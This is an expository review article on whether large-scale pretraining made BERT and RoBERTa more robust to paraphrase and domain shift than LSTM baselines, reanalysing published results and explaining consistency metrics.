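# Whether large-scale pretraining improved paraphrase robustness in the BERT era

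## The models, the tasks and three meanings of robustness

Paraphrase robustness is the degree to which a language model keeps giving the right answer when the wording of a text changes but its meaning does not. Whether large-scale pretraining improves it became an active research question between 2018 and 2021, when researchers in natural language processing moved from LSTM (long short-term memory) networks to models such as BERT. An LSTM, until then a standard text classifier, reads words in sequence and learns its task from labelled examples. BERT, which Google published in October 2018, learned from more than three billion words of books and encyclopedia articles before it saw any task. RoBERTa, Facebook's 2019 retrained version, learned from about ten times as much text. Both made fewer errors than LSTMs on the usual tests. Some researchers reported that they were also more robust, probably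 because of pretraining. Testing that claim requires knowing what pretraining, if any, the older models had and what "robust" meant in each experiment.

### How an LSTM baseline reads a text

An LSTM processes text one word at a time, with each word represented by a list of numbers called a word vector. At each step, it combines the current vector with a summary of the preceding words to produce a new summary, and learned gates control how much of the old summary it keeps. A bidirectional LSTM also processes the text from the last word to the first and joins the two summaries. A small final layer turns the result into an answer, such as the probability that a film review is positive.

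The baselines in the robustness studies were modest. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) used one bidirectional LSTM layer with 150 units, which has about 0.4 million weights by the standard count if there are 150 units in each direction. *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) tested LSTMs, convolutional networks, which scan a text through short windows of words, and a plain average of the word vectors. All of these models used the labelled examples of one task to learn how to combine words, but they did not learn their word vectors from those examples.

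### What static word vectors supply

The word vectors were pretrained. word2vec, a method from Google, trains a simple model to predict the words near a given word, so that words with similar surroundings get similar vectors. In *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) trained such vectors on one billion words of news, and their best phrase model on about 33 billion words. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) includes experiments on a news collection of six billion words. GloVe, a later method from Stanford, counts how often each pair of words occurs together and fits the vectors so that the dot product of two of them matches the logarithm of the pair's co-occurrence probability. Stanford NLP distributes GloVe vectors trained on 6 billion, 42 billion and 840 billion tokens (a token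 is a word or a piece of one).

Such vectors already carry some knowledge of synonyms. If an LSTM learns from labelled reviews that "dreadful" signals a bad film, it will probably react similarly to "awful", even if no labelled review contained that word, because the two vectors are close together. This knowledge is rough. The nearest neighbours of "frog" on Stanford's page include "toad", several Latin genus names and "lizard", and the page lists "man" and "woman" as a pair that is similar in one respect and opposite in another. The vectors are also static, so a word has the same one in every sentence. Mikolov and colleagues described word vectors as inherently limited because they ignore word order and can't represent idioms such as "Air Canada", whose meaning can't be worked out by combining "Air" and "Canada".

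Researchers nevertheless called the models built on these vectors "non-pretrained". Jin and colleagues applied the term to an LSTM whose GloVe vectors were trained on six billion tokens of Wikipedia and newswire. Hendrycks and colleagues listed an LSTM with word2vec among their models without pretraining. When Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger returned to the comparison in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024), they counted a bidirectional LSTM with GloVe vectors as trained from scratch.

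The label doesn't show how much text the baselines relied on. Hendrycks and colleagues put BERT's pretraining at roughly 3 billion tokens and GloVe's at roughly 840 billion, and concluded that the quantity of text cannot be the complete explanation for BERT's greater robustness. The quantity of stored numbers cannot be the complete explanation either, because the 840-billion-token GloVe set holds 300 numbers for each of 2.2 million words, or 660 million in total, six times as many as the smaller BERT has parameters. The difference is that unlabelled text had shaped only the word vectors in the baselines but every layer in BERT.

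### BERT and RoBERTa

BERT is a transformer, a network that processes all the words of a text at once. Each layer recomputes the vector of every word as a weighted mixture of the vectors of all the words around it, with weights that depend on the words. After a few layers, the vector for "cold" in "a cold beer" differs from the one in "a cold performance". *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced one version with 12 layers and 110 million parameters and another with 24 layers and 340 million.

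BERT has two pretraining tasks. In the main one, the network has to recover a random 15% of the tokens from the context on both sides. Training replaces 80% of these tokens with a blank marker and 10% with random tokens, and leaves 10% unchanged, so that the network doesn't come to depend on blanks, which later tasks don't contain. In the other task, the network sees two passages and has to predict whether the second followed the first in the original document, as it does in half the examples. The training text was 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia.

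Pretraining a model to fill in blanks gives some reason to expect robustness to paraphrase. To complete "impossibly ___ situations", the model has to spread probability across "contrived", "artificial" and "forced", so training rewards it for treating these words alike in that position. But "funny" also fits the blank, and a film critic who writes "funny" means something different. Experiments are needed to determine whether this training teaches a model which words mean the same thing or only which words can appear in the same place.

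Fine-tuning then adapts the network to a task. The researcher copies all the pretrained parameters, adds one new output layer and trains the whole network on labelled examples. For a choice between "positive" and "negative", the new layer of the smaller BERT has only 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights. Devlin and colleagues needed three passes over the data for most of their tasks. The labelled examples therefore adjust a network that already combines words, whereas an LSTM baseline must learn to do so from those same examples.

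RoBERTa keeps BERT's blank-filling exercise but changes other parts of the training. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, found that Google had not trained BERT for long enough. They dropped the two-passage exercise, chose new blanks on each pass through the text, trained longer with larger batches, and increased the text from 16 gigabytes to over 160 by adding news articles, web pages and stories.

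### The tasks

Most of the experiments use one of three tasks. In sentiment classification, the model labels a review as positive or negative. SST-2 contains short, pointed film reviews by critics, and IMDb contains full-length ones by ordinary viewers. Other datasets contain reviews of restaurants and products.

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, the statement that two small boys are wearing band uniforms contradicts a caption that describes them in soccer uniforms. SNLI contains 570,000 such pairs derived from image captions, and MultiNLI draws on transcribed speech, fiction and government reports.

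In semantic similarity tasks, a model scores how close two sentences are in meaning, and researchers measure how well its scores correlate with human ratings. A good result does not establish paraphrase robustness, because these tasks test whether a model recognises paraphrases. A robustness test rewords the input of some other task and checks whether the model's answer stays the same.

### One review, changed three ways

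One film review in Jin and colleagues' experiments reads, "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." The reviewer clearly disliked the film. Three kinds of robustness test change the sentence in different ways while preserving that opinion.

Robustness to natural shift means that a model trained on one source keeps its accuracy on another. To take an invented example, someone on another website who shares the critic's opinion might write, "I wanted to like this one, but nobody in it acts like an actual human being and after an hour I stopped caring." This is a new text by a different author in a different style, not an edit of the critic's sentence. Hendrycks and colleagues trained models on SST-2 and tested them on IMDb, then did the reverse. They compared models by the generalization gap, which is accuracy on test data like the training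 data minus accuracy on the other source. The survey *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) adds the condition that no data from the new source is available during training.

A person might reword the critic's own sentence as "The film forces its characters into such artificial situations that they lose all touch with reality" (also an invented example). The opinion, the film and the correct label stay the same, and only the phrasing changes. Average robustness to paraphrase is how well a model does over many such rewordings, none of them chosen for being difficult. Researchers can report plain accuracy on the rewordings or, as Srikanth and colleagues do, paraphrase consistency, the probability that the model is right on both or wrong on both of two phrasings. Their paraphrases need not mean exactly the same as the original. "The man saved 10% with a coupon" can replace "The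 man got a discount", provided that the label stays the same and the new sentence fits the situation.

Worst-case robustness to a synonym attack is a model's ability to withstand every synonym replacement, including the most damaging one that a search can find. Jin and colleagues' program, for example, searched for synonyms that would change an LSTM's answer. It replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully" in a review, and the LSTM then misclassified the review as positive. The usual measure of this robustness is after-attack accuracy, the share of test examples that the model still classifies correctly after the program has tried to change each of them.

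The last two meanings are easy to confuse. Let R(x) be the set of valid rewordings of a text x, meaning those that a human reader would accept as having the same meaning and label. Average robustness is the share of R(x) that the model gets right, averaged over all test texts. Worst-case robustness is the share of test texts for which the model gets every member of R(x) right, so it can never exceed average robustness. Natural shift does not involve R(x), because the texts from the new source are not rewordings of texts from the old one.

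Two models can therefore stand far apart on one measure and level on another. The percentages below are invented.

| Test | LSTM baseline | Pretrained transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews from the training site | 88 | 92 |
| Reviews from another site | 76 | 89 |
| Human paraphrases, on average | 82 | 88 |
| After a synonym attack | 4 | 4 |

The transformer loses 3 points on the new site and the LSTM loses 12, so the transformer is clearly more robust to natural shift. Under attack they tie at 4% accuracy, because out of every hundred reviews the search breaks 88 of the transformer's 92 correct answers and 84 of the LSTM's 88.

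Ordinary error rates can produce such a tie. A review with five replaceable words, each with three possible synonyms, has 4^5 = 1,024 versions, including the original. If a model has a 2% chance of error on each of the 1,023 altered versions, independently of the others, its average accuracy on them is 98%, but its chance of getting them all right is 0.98^1,023, or about one in a billion. A model with a 10% error rate would also almost certainly get at least one wrong. Real errors are not independent, since versions that share an awkward word tend to fail together, and real models have higher worst-case accuracy than this calculation implies. Still, two models whose average error rates differ fivefold can have nearly the same worst-case score.

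After-attack accuracy is an estimate of worst-case accuracy. A search that stops early will miss some damaging rewordings and make the model look more robust than it is, while a search that allows replacements that change the meaning will make it look less robust.

Researchers have not always used separate names for the three meanings. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) notes that earlier work usually treated worst-case attacks and shifts between sources as separate subjects, and proposes to unify them by treating an attack as a subtle shift. The working definition in *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), also a survey, covers paraphrases, shifts and deliberate manipulation. Such a broad definition is harmless in a survey, but it becomes misleading when someone later cites a result about shifts between sources as support for a claim about paraphrase.

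Research after the BERT era still distinguishes average-case from worst-case robustness. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) places the two at opposite ends of a spectrum and proposes training for robustness to most perturbations instead of all, though its experiments use images. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) measures the average case by comparing a model's accuracy on the original questions with its accuracy on one paraphrase of each. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) looks at the worst wording instead. For Meta's Llama-2-13b-chat, the reward for the best of several equivalent prompts could be twice the reward for the worst.

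### The argument under test

The case for a benefit from pretraining runs as follows:

1. Pretrained transformers scored higher than LSTM baselines on robustness tests.
2. Those tests measured robustness to paraphrase.
3. Pretraining caused the difference.

If all three hold, large-scale pretraining improved paraphrase robustness in the BERT era.

To show that one model scores higher than another, a study has to train both on the same labelled examples and give them the same tests. It also has to specify the measure. A model that gets 60% right everywhere has no generalization gap, so on that measure it beats a model that falls from 95% to 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues included a model that ignores word order partly because they thought it might be stable in this way. Small differences also need repeated runs. Devlin and colleagues found that fine-tuning the larger BERT was unstable on some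 small datasets, and they kept the best of several restarts.

Showing that a test measured paraphrase robustness requires pairs of texts that people have confirmed share the same meaning and label. Training on SST-2 and testing on IMDb provides no such pairs. A synonym attack produces pairs, but a program chooses the replacements using automatic similarity measures, so people have to check the pairs afterwards. The evidence should also make clear whether the result is for the average rewording or the worst one.

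The premise that pretraining caused the improvement requires the most evidence, because BERT and an LSTM baseline differ in much besides pretraining. BERT has 110 million parameters, compared with perhaps 0.4 million in the LSTM outside its word vectors. It also splits words into pieces and attends to the whole text at once, while the LSTM reads whole words in sequence. Given a pair of sentences, BERT reads both together, but Hendrycks and colleagues' LSTM encoded each separately and compared the results. The cleanest evidence would come from training the same transformer twice on the same labelled examples, starting once from BERT's parameters and once from random ones. Testing an LSTM pretrained in all its layers would also help. Comparing BERT with RoBERTa holds the type of network nearly constant, but Liu and colleagues changed the amount of text, the length of training and the pretraining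 tasks together, so we couldn't tell which change produced an advantage for RoBERTa.

The three premises must also hold for the same tests. Higher scores on reviews from a new site cannot be combined with a well-checked set of paraphrases if nobody compared the two kinds of model on those paraphrases.

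## Accuracy on text from a different source

Much of the evidence that pretrained transformers are more robust than LSTMs concerns natural shift. Hendrycks and colleagues compared thirteen models on seven datasets and concluded that transformers lose far less performance when the text comes from a new source. Their tables support this well for sentence similarity, fairly well for film reviews and hardly at all for restaurant reviews. They published no score for any older model on two of the seven datasets.

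### Thirteen models and seven datasets

The simplest of the thirteen models counts the words in a text and ignores their order. Six combine word2vec or GloVe vectors using a plain average, an LSTM or a convolutional network (ConvNet). The older model for reading comprehension is DocQA, a question-answering network that uses GloVe vectors. The other five are pretrained transformers: BERT Base (12 layers), BERT Large (24 layers), RoBERTa Large, ALBERT (which uses the same weights in every layer) and DistilBERT (a smaller network trained to imitate BERT).

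Hendrycks and colleagues created each shift by splitting a dataset by a recorded attribute, such as restaurant type, or by pairing two datasets that share a task. They did not edit any text.

| Dataset | Task | Training and test sources | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 and IMDb | Positive or negative film review | Critics' short reviews and viewers' long ones | Accuracy |
| Yelp | Positive or negative restaurant review | American, Chinese, Italian and Japanese restaurants | Accuracy |
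| Amazon | Star rating of a product review, 1 to 5 | Five kinds of clothing, plus music and films | Accuracy |
| STS-B | Similarity of two sentences | Image and video captions; two kinds of news text | Correlation with human ratings |
| ReCoRD | Question about a news article | CNN and the Daily Mail | Exact match |
| MNLI | Natural language inference | Telephone calls, then letters and face-to-face talk | Accuracy |

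The measure is the generalization gap. Any difference between the two sources can contribute to it, including topic, length, vocabulary and how hard the texts are to classify.

### The similarity result

For their main result, on STS-B, Hendrycks and colleagues trained models to rate the similarity of two image captions and then tested them on pairs of video captions. The score is the correlation between the model's ratings and people's, multiplied by 100. The GloVe LSTM fell from 79.8 to 43.1, while BERT Base fell from 91.8 to 89.5 and RoBERTa went from 94.2 to 94.3. The result was similar in the other direction, from video captions to image captions: the LSTM fell from 85.6 to 49.0, BERT Base from 92.4 to 85.8 and RoBERTa from 94.9 to 90.4. Hendrycks and colleagues report that the LSTM lost over 35% on video captions, but they are counting points of correlation, and the relative loss was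 46%.

The older models had a disadvantage on this task unrelated to the new source. They encoded the two sentences separately and rated their similarity by the cosine of the angle between the resulting vectors, with no trained layer to compare them. The LSTM therefore had to learn, from image captions alone, to encode sentences so that these angles matched human judgements, and the match may not hold for sentences about other things. BERT reads both sentences together and has a trained output layer for the rating.

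The size of the transformers' advantage also depends a lot on which older network they are compared with. Under the same cosine rule, the GloVe ConvNet lost 24.1 points on video captions and the word2vec ConvNet lost 19.8, while the corresponding LSTMs lost 36.7 and 37.4. The transformers did have an advantage, since even the best of these older models lost over eight times as much as BERT Base. The paper's opening pages feature an LSTM as the older model.

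### Film reviews, news and restaurants

For sentiment classification the older models had a small trained network on top, so the comparison is fairer. The gaps for film reviews are much closer together, at least in one direction:

| Model | Trained on SST-2, tested on IMDb | Gap | Trained on IMDb, tested on SST-2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec LSTM | 87.5 → 78.0 | 9.5 | 89.9 → 63.7 | 26.3 |
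| GloVe LSTM | 87.4 → 82.1 | 5.3 | 91.3 → 79.9 | 11.4 |
| GloVe ConvNet | 84.8 → 81.0 | 3.8 | 91.0 → 80.0 | 10.9 |
| BERT Base | 91.9 → 87.5 | 4.4 | 91.8 → 87.6 | 4.3 |
| BERT Large | 93.6 → 88.3 | 5.3 | 92.9 → 88.6 | 4.3 |
| RoBERTa | 95.6 → 92.8 | 2.8 | 94.3 → 91.0 | 3.4 |

The first number in each pair is accuracy on the training source. When trained on SST-2 and tested on IMDb, the GloVe ConvNet has a smaller gap than BERT Base, and BERT Large has the same gap as the GloVe LSTM. By this measure, only RoBERTa is more robust than the better older models. When trained on IMDb and tested on SST-2, however, every transformer loses less than half as much accuracy as any of the three older networks.

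Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, explain how such a contradiction can arise. The usual gap, which they call the source drop, compares scores on two test sets, and one of them may simply be harder. They propose also measuring a target drop, which compares two models on the same test set. Write SS for the score of a model trained and tested on the source, TT for one trained and tested on the target, and ST for one trained on the source and tested on the target. Then

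source drop = SS − ST,
target drop = TT − ST,
source drop = target drop + (SS − TT).

The last term is the difference in difficulty between the two sources, which does not reflect how well a model transfers. Calderon and colleagues measured both drops in more than 14,000 shifts across seven tasks. For fine-tuned models, the difference in difficulty accounted for 83% of the variation in the source drop on NLI and 34% on sentiment classification.

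The film review table has the numbers needed for this correction. The GloVe LSTM reaches 91.3% on IMDb when it trains there but only 87.4% on SST-2 when it trains there, so IMDb is the easier test for it, which hides part of its loss when it moves from SST-2 to IMDb. Its target drop is 9.2 points (91.3 − 82.1), compared with 4.3 for BERT Base (91.8 − 87.5), 4.6 for BERT Large and 1.5 for RoBERTa. The GloVe ConvNet, which looked more robust than BERT Base, has a target drop of 10.0. Averaged over the two directions, the source drop and the target drop are equal by construction. That average is about 8 points for the GloVe LSTM, 7 for the GloVe ConvNet, between 4 and 5 for the two BERTs and 3 for RoBERTa. The calculation is rougher here than in Calderon and colleagues' own benchmark, where every source of a task supplied the same amount of labelled data. But it supports the claim that BERT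 transfers better between kinds of film review, and it suggests that the small gaps from SST-2 to IMDb understate BERT's advantage.

The same correction weakens the result on news questions. When the models trained on CNN articles and answered questions about Daily Mail articles, DocQA lost 9.3 points, BERT Base lost 6.6 and RoBERTa gained 0.7. In the opposite direction, DocQA gained 6.2 points and BERT Base gained 3.6, so the Daily Mail questions are evidently harder for both, as Hendrycks and colleagues also noticed. Compared with models trained on the Daily Mail, DocQA lost only 1.1 points and BERT Base 1.5. BERT Base answered more questions correctly (46.7% against 29.7%), but neither model lost much accuracy from the change of source.

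On restaurant reviews, nearly all the models transferred well. Averaged over the twelve pairs of different cuisines, accuracy fell by 1.3 points for the GloVe LSTM, 0.8 for the word2vec LSTM, 0.7 for the GloVe ConvNet, 0.8 for BERT Base and 0.9 for RoBERTa. Only the models based on word counts or plain averages of word vectors lost clearly more. Almost every accuracy in this table is a multiple of 0.2, which suggests test sets of about 500 reviews. At that size and an accuracy near 90%, the standard error of a single score is about 1.3 points, so the differences between the five models listed are probably noise.

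We can't compare BERT Base with an LSTM on the remaining two datasets. The MNLI table includes only transformers. BERT Base got 81.4% on telephone conversations, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face talk, but we can't tell whether an LSTM would have been as steady. For Amazon reviews, Hendrycks and colleagues published results only for BERT Base, which transferred well among men's, women's and baby clothing and badly from baby clothing to music.

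Larger models did not reliably lose less accuracy on text from a different source. BERT Large lost more than BERT Base from SST-2 to IMDb and on three of the four similarity transfers, and increasing the size of ALBERT did not help either. Calderon and colleagues later found the opposite across a wider range of tasks, with larger fine-tuned models losing less, especially in classification. In their tests, RoBERTa's large version lost an average of 3.0 points on sentiment and 1.5 on NLI. But it lost 23.9 points on the finer-grained task of judging sentiment towards one aspect of a product or restaurant.

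### The split that contains paraphrases

These seven datasets contain no test items that are rewordings of each other with a known shared answer, so the study can't measure paraphrase consistency. But the MSRpar part of STS-B looks like an exception, because its sentences come from a Microsoft collection of news sentences that researchers assembled to study paraphrase. Hendrycks and colleagues tested models on a shift between this source and pairs of news headlines.

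For models trained on headlines, scores fell from 69.9 on headlines to 25.4 on MSRpar for the GloVe LSTM, from 87.0 to 69.9 for BERT Base, from 88.3 to 63.6 for BERT Large and from 91.3 to 75.5 for RoBERTa. These are the largest losses for BERT and RoBERTa in the study's tables. Part of each loss again reflects a harder test, since even BERT Base trained on MSRpar scored only 78.8 there. The target drop, measured against the same model trained on MSRpar, is 21.3 points for the LSTM, 8.9 for BERT Base, 18.0 for BERT Large and 11.3 for RoBERTa. The transformers also did better than the LSTM by this measure, although BERT Large's drop was close to the LSTM's.

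MSRpar is a similarity task like the others in STS-B, so it does not show whether a model's answers stay the same when the input is reworded. The results are evidence about transfer from headlines to a particular kind of news sentence.

### Noticing unfamiliar text

Hendrycks and colleagues also tested whether a model's confidence drops on text unlike its training data. They trained classifiers on SST-2 film reviews, mixed in text from five other collections, such as newsgroup posts, image captions and translation data, and flagged inputs on which the model had low confidence. They set the threshold to catch 95% of the outside texts and measured the share of ordinary film reviews that were also flagged. Guessing would give a false alarm rate of 95%. The average rate was 85.4% for the GloVe LSTM, 63.1% for the GloVe ConvNet and 33.0% for BERT Base. RoBERTa, the best model on film reviews,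 had a rate of 43.0%, worse than BERT Base, so transfer and detection performance are not closely linked. A system could use low confidence to refer unusual inputs to a person, but this wouldn't help with good paraphrases of film reviews, because they are not unusual inputs.

### Question answering on new kinds of text

Two datasets usually differ in more than their source, which complicates all these comparisons. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) removed most of the other differences. They built four new test sets for SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs in which the answer is a phrase from the paragraph. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could, with the same crowd worker instructions and paragraph length, and collected roughly 8,000 to 10,000 questions for each set. One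 set used new Wikipedia articles, and the others used New York Times articles, Reddit posts, and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products.

They then ran more than 100 models that research groups had submitted to the SQuAD leaderboard. The models were scored by F1, which measures the word overlap between a model's answer and a reference answer. On the new Wikipedia questions, the scores were on average within 1.5 points of the old ones, so the rebuilt procedure caused little of the change on the other sources. The average drop was 3.8 points on the New York Times, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon reviews.

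| Who answered | SQuAD | Amazon reviews | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 77.2 | 56.2 | 21.0 |
| BiDAF with self-attention and ELMo | 85.9 | 69.2 | 16.7 |
| BERT Large | 92.7 | 80.8 | 11.9 |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 81.7 | 13.4 |
| XLNet-123 | 94.9 | 85.7 | 9.2 |
| People | 95.1 | 92.1 | 3.0 |

BiDAF is an LSTM-based reader that uses static word vectors. ELMo replaces these with vectors from an LSTM pretrained on unlabelled text, so a word's vector depends on its sentence. XLNet is another pretrained transformer. The human readers were graduate students and postdoctoral researchers among the paper's own authors, who practised on 500 questions and then answered about 1,000 from each test set. Nobody trained models on Amazon questions, so a target drop can't be calculated, and the human results are needed to judge whether the new questions are harder. Because people lost very little accuracy, the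 new questions can't be much harder for a competent reader, and most of the models' losses reflect poor transfer.

The models with more pretraining have smaller gaps in this table, as in the work of Hendrycks and colleagues. But Miller and colleagues also found that a model's score on the new text rises almost linearly with its score on SQuAD. Each extra point on SQuAD corresponds to 1.36 extra points on Amazon reviews, so models that score higher on SQuAD automatically have smaller gaps. BERT Large scores 15.5 points higher than BiDAF on SQuAD, so according to the linear fit its gap should be 0.36 × 15.5 ≈ 5.6 points smaller. The actual difference is 9.1 points. Well over half of BERT's apparent gain in robustness over BiDAF would therefore be expected of any model that scored as well on SQuAD, whatever the reason. Some of the remaining 3.5 points may be an artefact of fitting a straight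 line, since a slightly curved one fits better.

Pretraining also did not make every model robust to a change in text source. XLNet, the best model on SQuAD, lost nearly 10 F1 points on New York Times articles. Models with similar SQuAD scores lost far less, and a close variant of XLNet did not have the problem.

Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, extended this work to more than 350 transformers and added eleven existing question-answering datasets to the four new test sets. They define effective robustness as the amount by which a model's score on new text exceeds what its SQuAD score predicts. Fully fine-tuned models of all kinds fell on about the same line relating SQuAD scores to scores on new text, and the number of parameters in BERT and GPT-2 had little relation to effective robustness.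 Models that answered without any training on SQuAD, or with only a few examples in the prompt, scored higher on new text than that line predicted. The study included no LSTMs, so it can't show whether pretraining changed effective robustness or only raised scores along the same line.

### Newer tests of BERT and RoBERTa

Researchers have continued to test these models on natural shift, usually to study newer training methods. In *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification* (2026), Harkare, Suresh Babu and Kulkarni fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on 10,000 examples from one of four sources: IMDb film reviews, Amazon product reviews, hotel reviews or tweets. They repeated each run with eight random seeds, so their averages are steadier than the result of a single run.

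The gaps among the three kinds of review were moderate, but tweets were much harder. RoBERTa fell from an F1 of 0.933 on IMDb to 0.622 on tweets, and BERT fell from 0.913 to 0.690. Averaged over the three review sources, RoBERTa's gap on tweets was 0.271 and BERT's was 0.240, although RoBERTa was the better model on every source when it trained there. Part of this loss again reflects the difficulty of the target, since even when trained on tweets RoBERTa reached only 0.856 and BERT 0.826. Measured against those scores, the target drops were about 0.18 for RoBERTa and 0.13 for BERT, so RoBERTa still lost more. This qualifies the 2020 ordering, in which RoBERTa had the smallest gaps on film reviews.

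The gaps published by Harkare and colleagues ignore the sign of the difference, so their average counts improvements as losses. For example, BERT trained on tweets scores higher on hotel reviews (0.895) than on tweets (0.826). The figures for tweets as the target are not affected.

Two other 2026 studies compared a transformer with simpler methods. One, *Cross-Dataset Bloom Question Classification*, sorted exam questions from five datasets by the kind of thinking they require. Fine-tuned BERT scored between 0.76 and 0.91 on questions from its training dataset and 0.28 lower on average on the other four. A support vector machine, a classical classifier that used weighted word counts, gained 0.02 on one transfer where BERT lost 0.04, but that transfer was an exception for both.

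*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) tested fake news detectors on one well-known corpus. A pretrained transformer did best when the training and test articles came from a random split, but the ranking reversed when the two sets covered different topics. The transformer had an F1 of 0.9995 on validation articles from its training topics and 0.2592 on articles from new topics. The paper attributes this to shortcuts, features of the corpus that happen to separate true from false articles within familiar topics, and finds that the larger model relied on them more. The corpus is an extreme case, since almost any capable model scores near 100% on the random split, but it shows that a transformer can transfer worse than a simpler model when the training data contains such shortcuts.

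### Wrong labels in the training data

Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022), in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, tested ten of the models that Hendrycks and colleagues had used and found that the LSTMs were more robust than the transformers. However, they tested robustness to wrong training labels. They flipped the labels of 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the training reviews in SST-2 and IMDb and measured how much accuracy fell. The texts stayed the same and came from the same source. At 50% the labels contain no information, and every model falls to about 50% accuracy. Above 50%, most labels are wrong, and the reported accuracies rise again.

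At 30% flipped labels, Mishra and colleagues' summary gives the transformers 80.39% and the LSTMs 82.93%. The appendix describes such group figures as averages, but nearly all of them match the best single model in each group in one of two tables of individual results. Those tables disagree, and the paper does not reconcile them. In the table of maximum validation accuracy, RoBERTa has 88.65% and BERT Large has 87.97% at this level, both well above the GloVe LSTM's 81.67% and the word2vec LSTM's 82.93%. Only BERT Base, at 80.39%, is below the LSTMs. In the other table, RoBERTa has 69.75% and BERT Large has 72.47%. The true average for the three transformers is 85.7% in the first table and 74.2% in the second, against about 82% for the LSTMs in both, so whether the transformers or the LSTMs were more accurate depends on which table is right.

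Their robustness score is also flawed. For steps up to 50% flipped labels, it divides the change in the share of flipped labels by the change in accuracy, so it becomes very large when accuracy barely changes. For steps beyond 50%, it inverts the ratio. In the table of maximum accuracies, the plain average of word2vec vectors fell from 80.76% to 80.53% when 30% of the labels were wrong, a ratio of about 130. RoBERTa fell from 94.85% to 88.65%, a ratio of about 5. By this measure the word average is far more robust, although RoBERTa's accuracy was still about 8 percentage points higher.

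One result counts against the transformers. With 70% of the labels flipped, RoBERTa scored 50.86% in both tables, while both LSTMs stayed near 80% or above. RoBERTa and BERT Large had exactly the same score in the table of maximum accuracies with 50% of the labels flipped, as would happen if the networks gave every review the same label. Fine-tuning probably collapsed in the 70% run, but Mishra and colleagues don't report how often this happened over repeated runs.

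## Whether answers stay the same when a sentence is paraphrased

Testing whether a model's answer stays the same when a sentence is paraphrased requires several phrasings of the same problem, which Hendrycks and colleagues' datasets lack. Other researchers wrote or generated such phrasings, and three groups used them to compare LSTMs with pretrained transformers. Srikanth and colleagues made the most careful comparison, but they published it in 2024, after BERT had gained its reputation for robustness. Their LSTM changed its answers more often than the BERT-era transformers did. Part of that difference follows from the LSTM's lower accuracy, and the size of the rest depends on how the researchers chose the problems.

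### How paraphrase consistency works

Accuracy can stay the same even when rewording changes a model's answers, for example if ten right answers become wrong and ten wrong answers become right. Paraphrase consistency (P_C) is the probability that a model is right on both of two phrasings or wrong on both, so either kind of change lowers it.

Suppose that a problem has a set of paraphrases, and let θ be the share of them that the model gets right. Two phrasings drawn at random from the set are both right with probability θ² and both wrong with probability (1 − θ)². Averaging over all the problems, which the symbol E stands for, gives

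P_C = E[θ²] + E[(1 − θ)²].

Because θ² + (1 − θ)² equals 1 − 2θ(1 − θ), this is the same as

P_C = 1 − 2·E[θ(1 − θ)].

The quantity θ(1 − θ) is zero when the model gets every phrasing of a problem right or every phrasing wrong, and largest when it gets half of them right.

Consistency has a floor that depends on accuracy. Let A be the model's accuracy over all the paraphrases, which is the average of θ if every problem counts equally. The curve θ(1 − θ) bends downwards, so its average over the problems can't exceed its value at the average, A(1 − A). Therefore

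P_C ≥ 1 − 2A(1 − A).

On a task with two labels, if a model's errors on a sentence and its paraphrase were independent, it would give both the same answer 50% of the time at 50% accuracy, 68% at 80% accuracy and 82% at 90% accuracy. Part of a more accurate model's higher consistency therefore comes from its accuracy, so we can't rank models by consistency alone.

Srikanth and colleagues adjust for this by asking how much of the variation in a model's correctness comes from phrasing. Score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The variance of these scores is A(1 − A), and it splits into two parts:

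A(1 − A) = E[θ(1 − θ)] + E[(θ − A)²].

E[θ(1 − θ)] is the variation between phrasings of the same problem, and E[(θ − A)²] is the variation between easy problems and hard ones. Dividing the variation between phrasings by the total gives

share due to phrasing = (1 − P_C) / (2A(1 − A)).

The share is 0% if phrasing never matters and 100% if consistency is at its floor. Three invented models with the same accuracy of 80% show the range:

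| Behaviour on 100 problems | Consistency | Share due to phrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Always right on 80 problems, always wrong on 20 | 100% | 0% |
| Always right on 50 problems, right on 60% of the phrasings of the other 50 | 76% | 75% |
| Right on 80% of the phrasings of every problem | 68% | 100% |

An ordinary test set has one phrasing per problem and can't distinguish these models.

### The problems and their paraphrases

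Srikanth and colleagues built the ParaNLU dataset from two existing kinds of reasoning problem. Three-quarters of it comes from defeasible (open to revision) inference, or δ-NLI. Each problem gives the model a premise, an uncertain hypothesis and an update, and the model must predict whether the update makes the hypothesis more or less likely. In one example, a woman throws a ball down a bowling alley, and the hypothesis is that she is getting a strike. The update that the ball falls in the gutter first makes this less likely. The δ-NLI problems are drawn from image captions (δ-SNLI), everyday events (δ-ATOMIC) and social norms (δ-SOCIAL, which has no premises).

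The remaining quarter comes from abductive inference (α-NLI), in which the model picks which of two hypotheses better explains a pair of observations. For example, George decides to buy a television, and later it turns out just as he had hoped. The model must choose whether the screen was cracked or he unpacked the set and put it where he wanted it.

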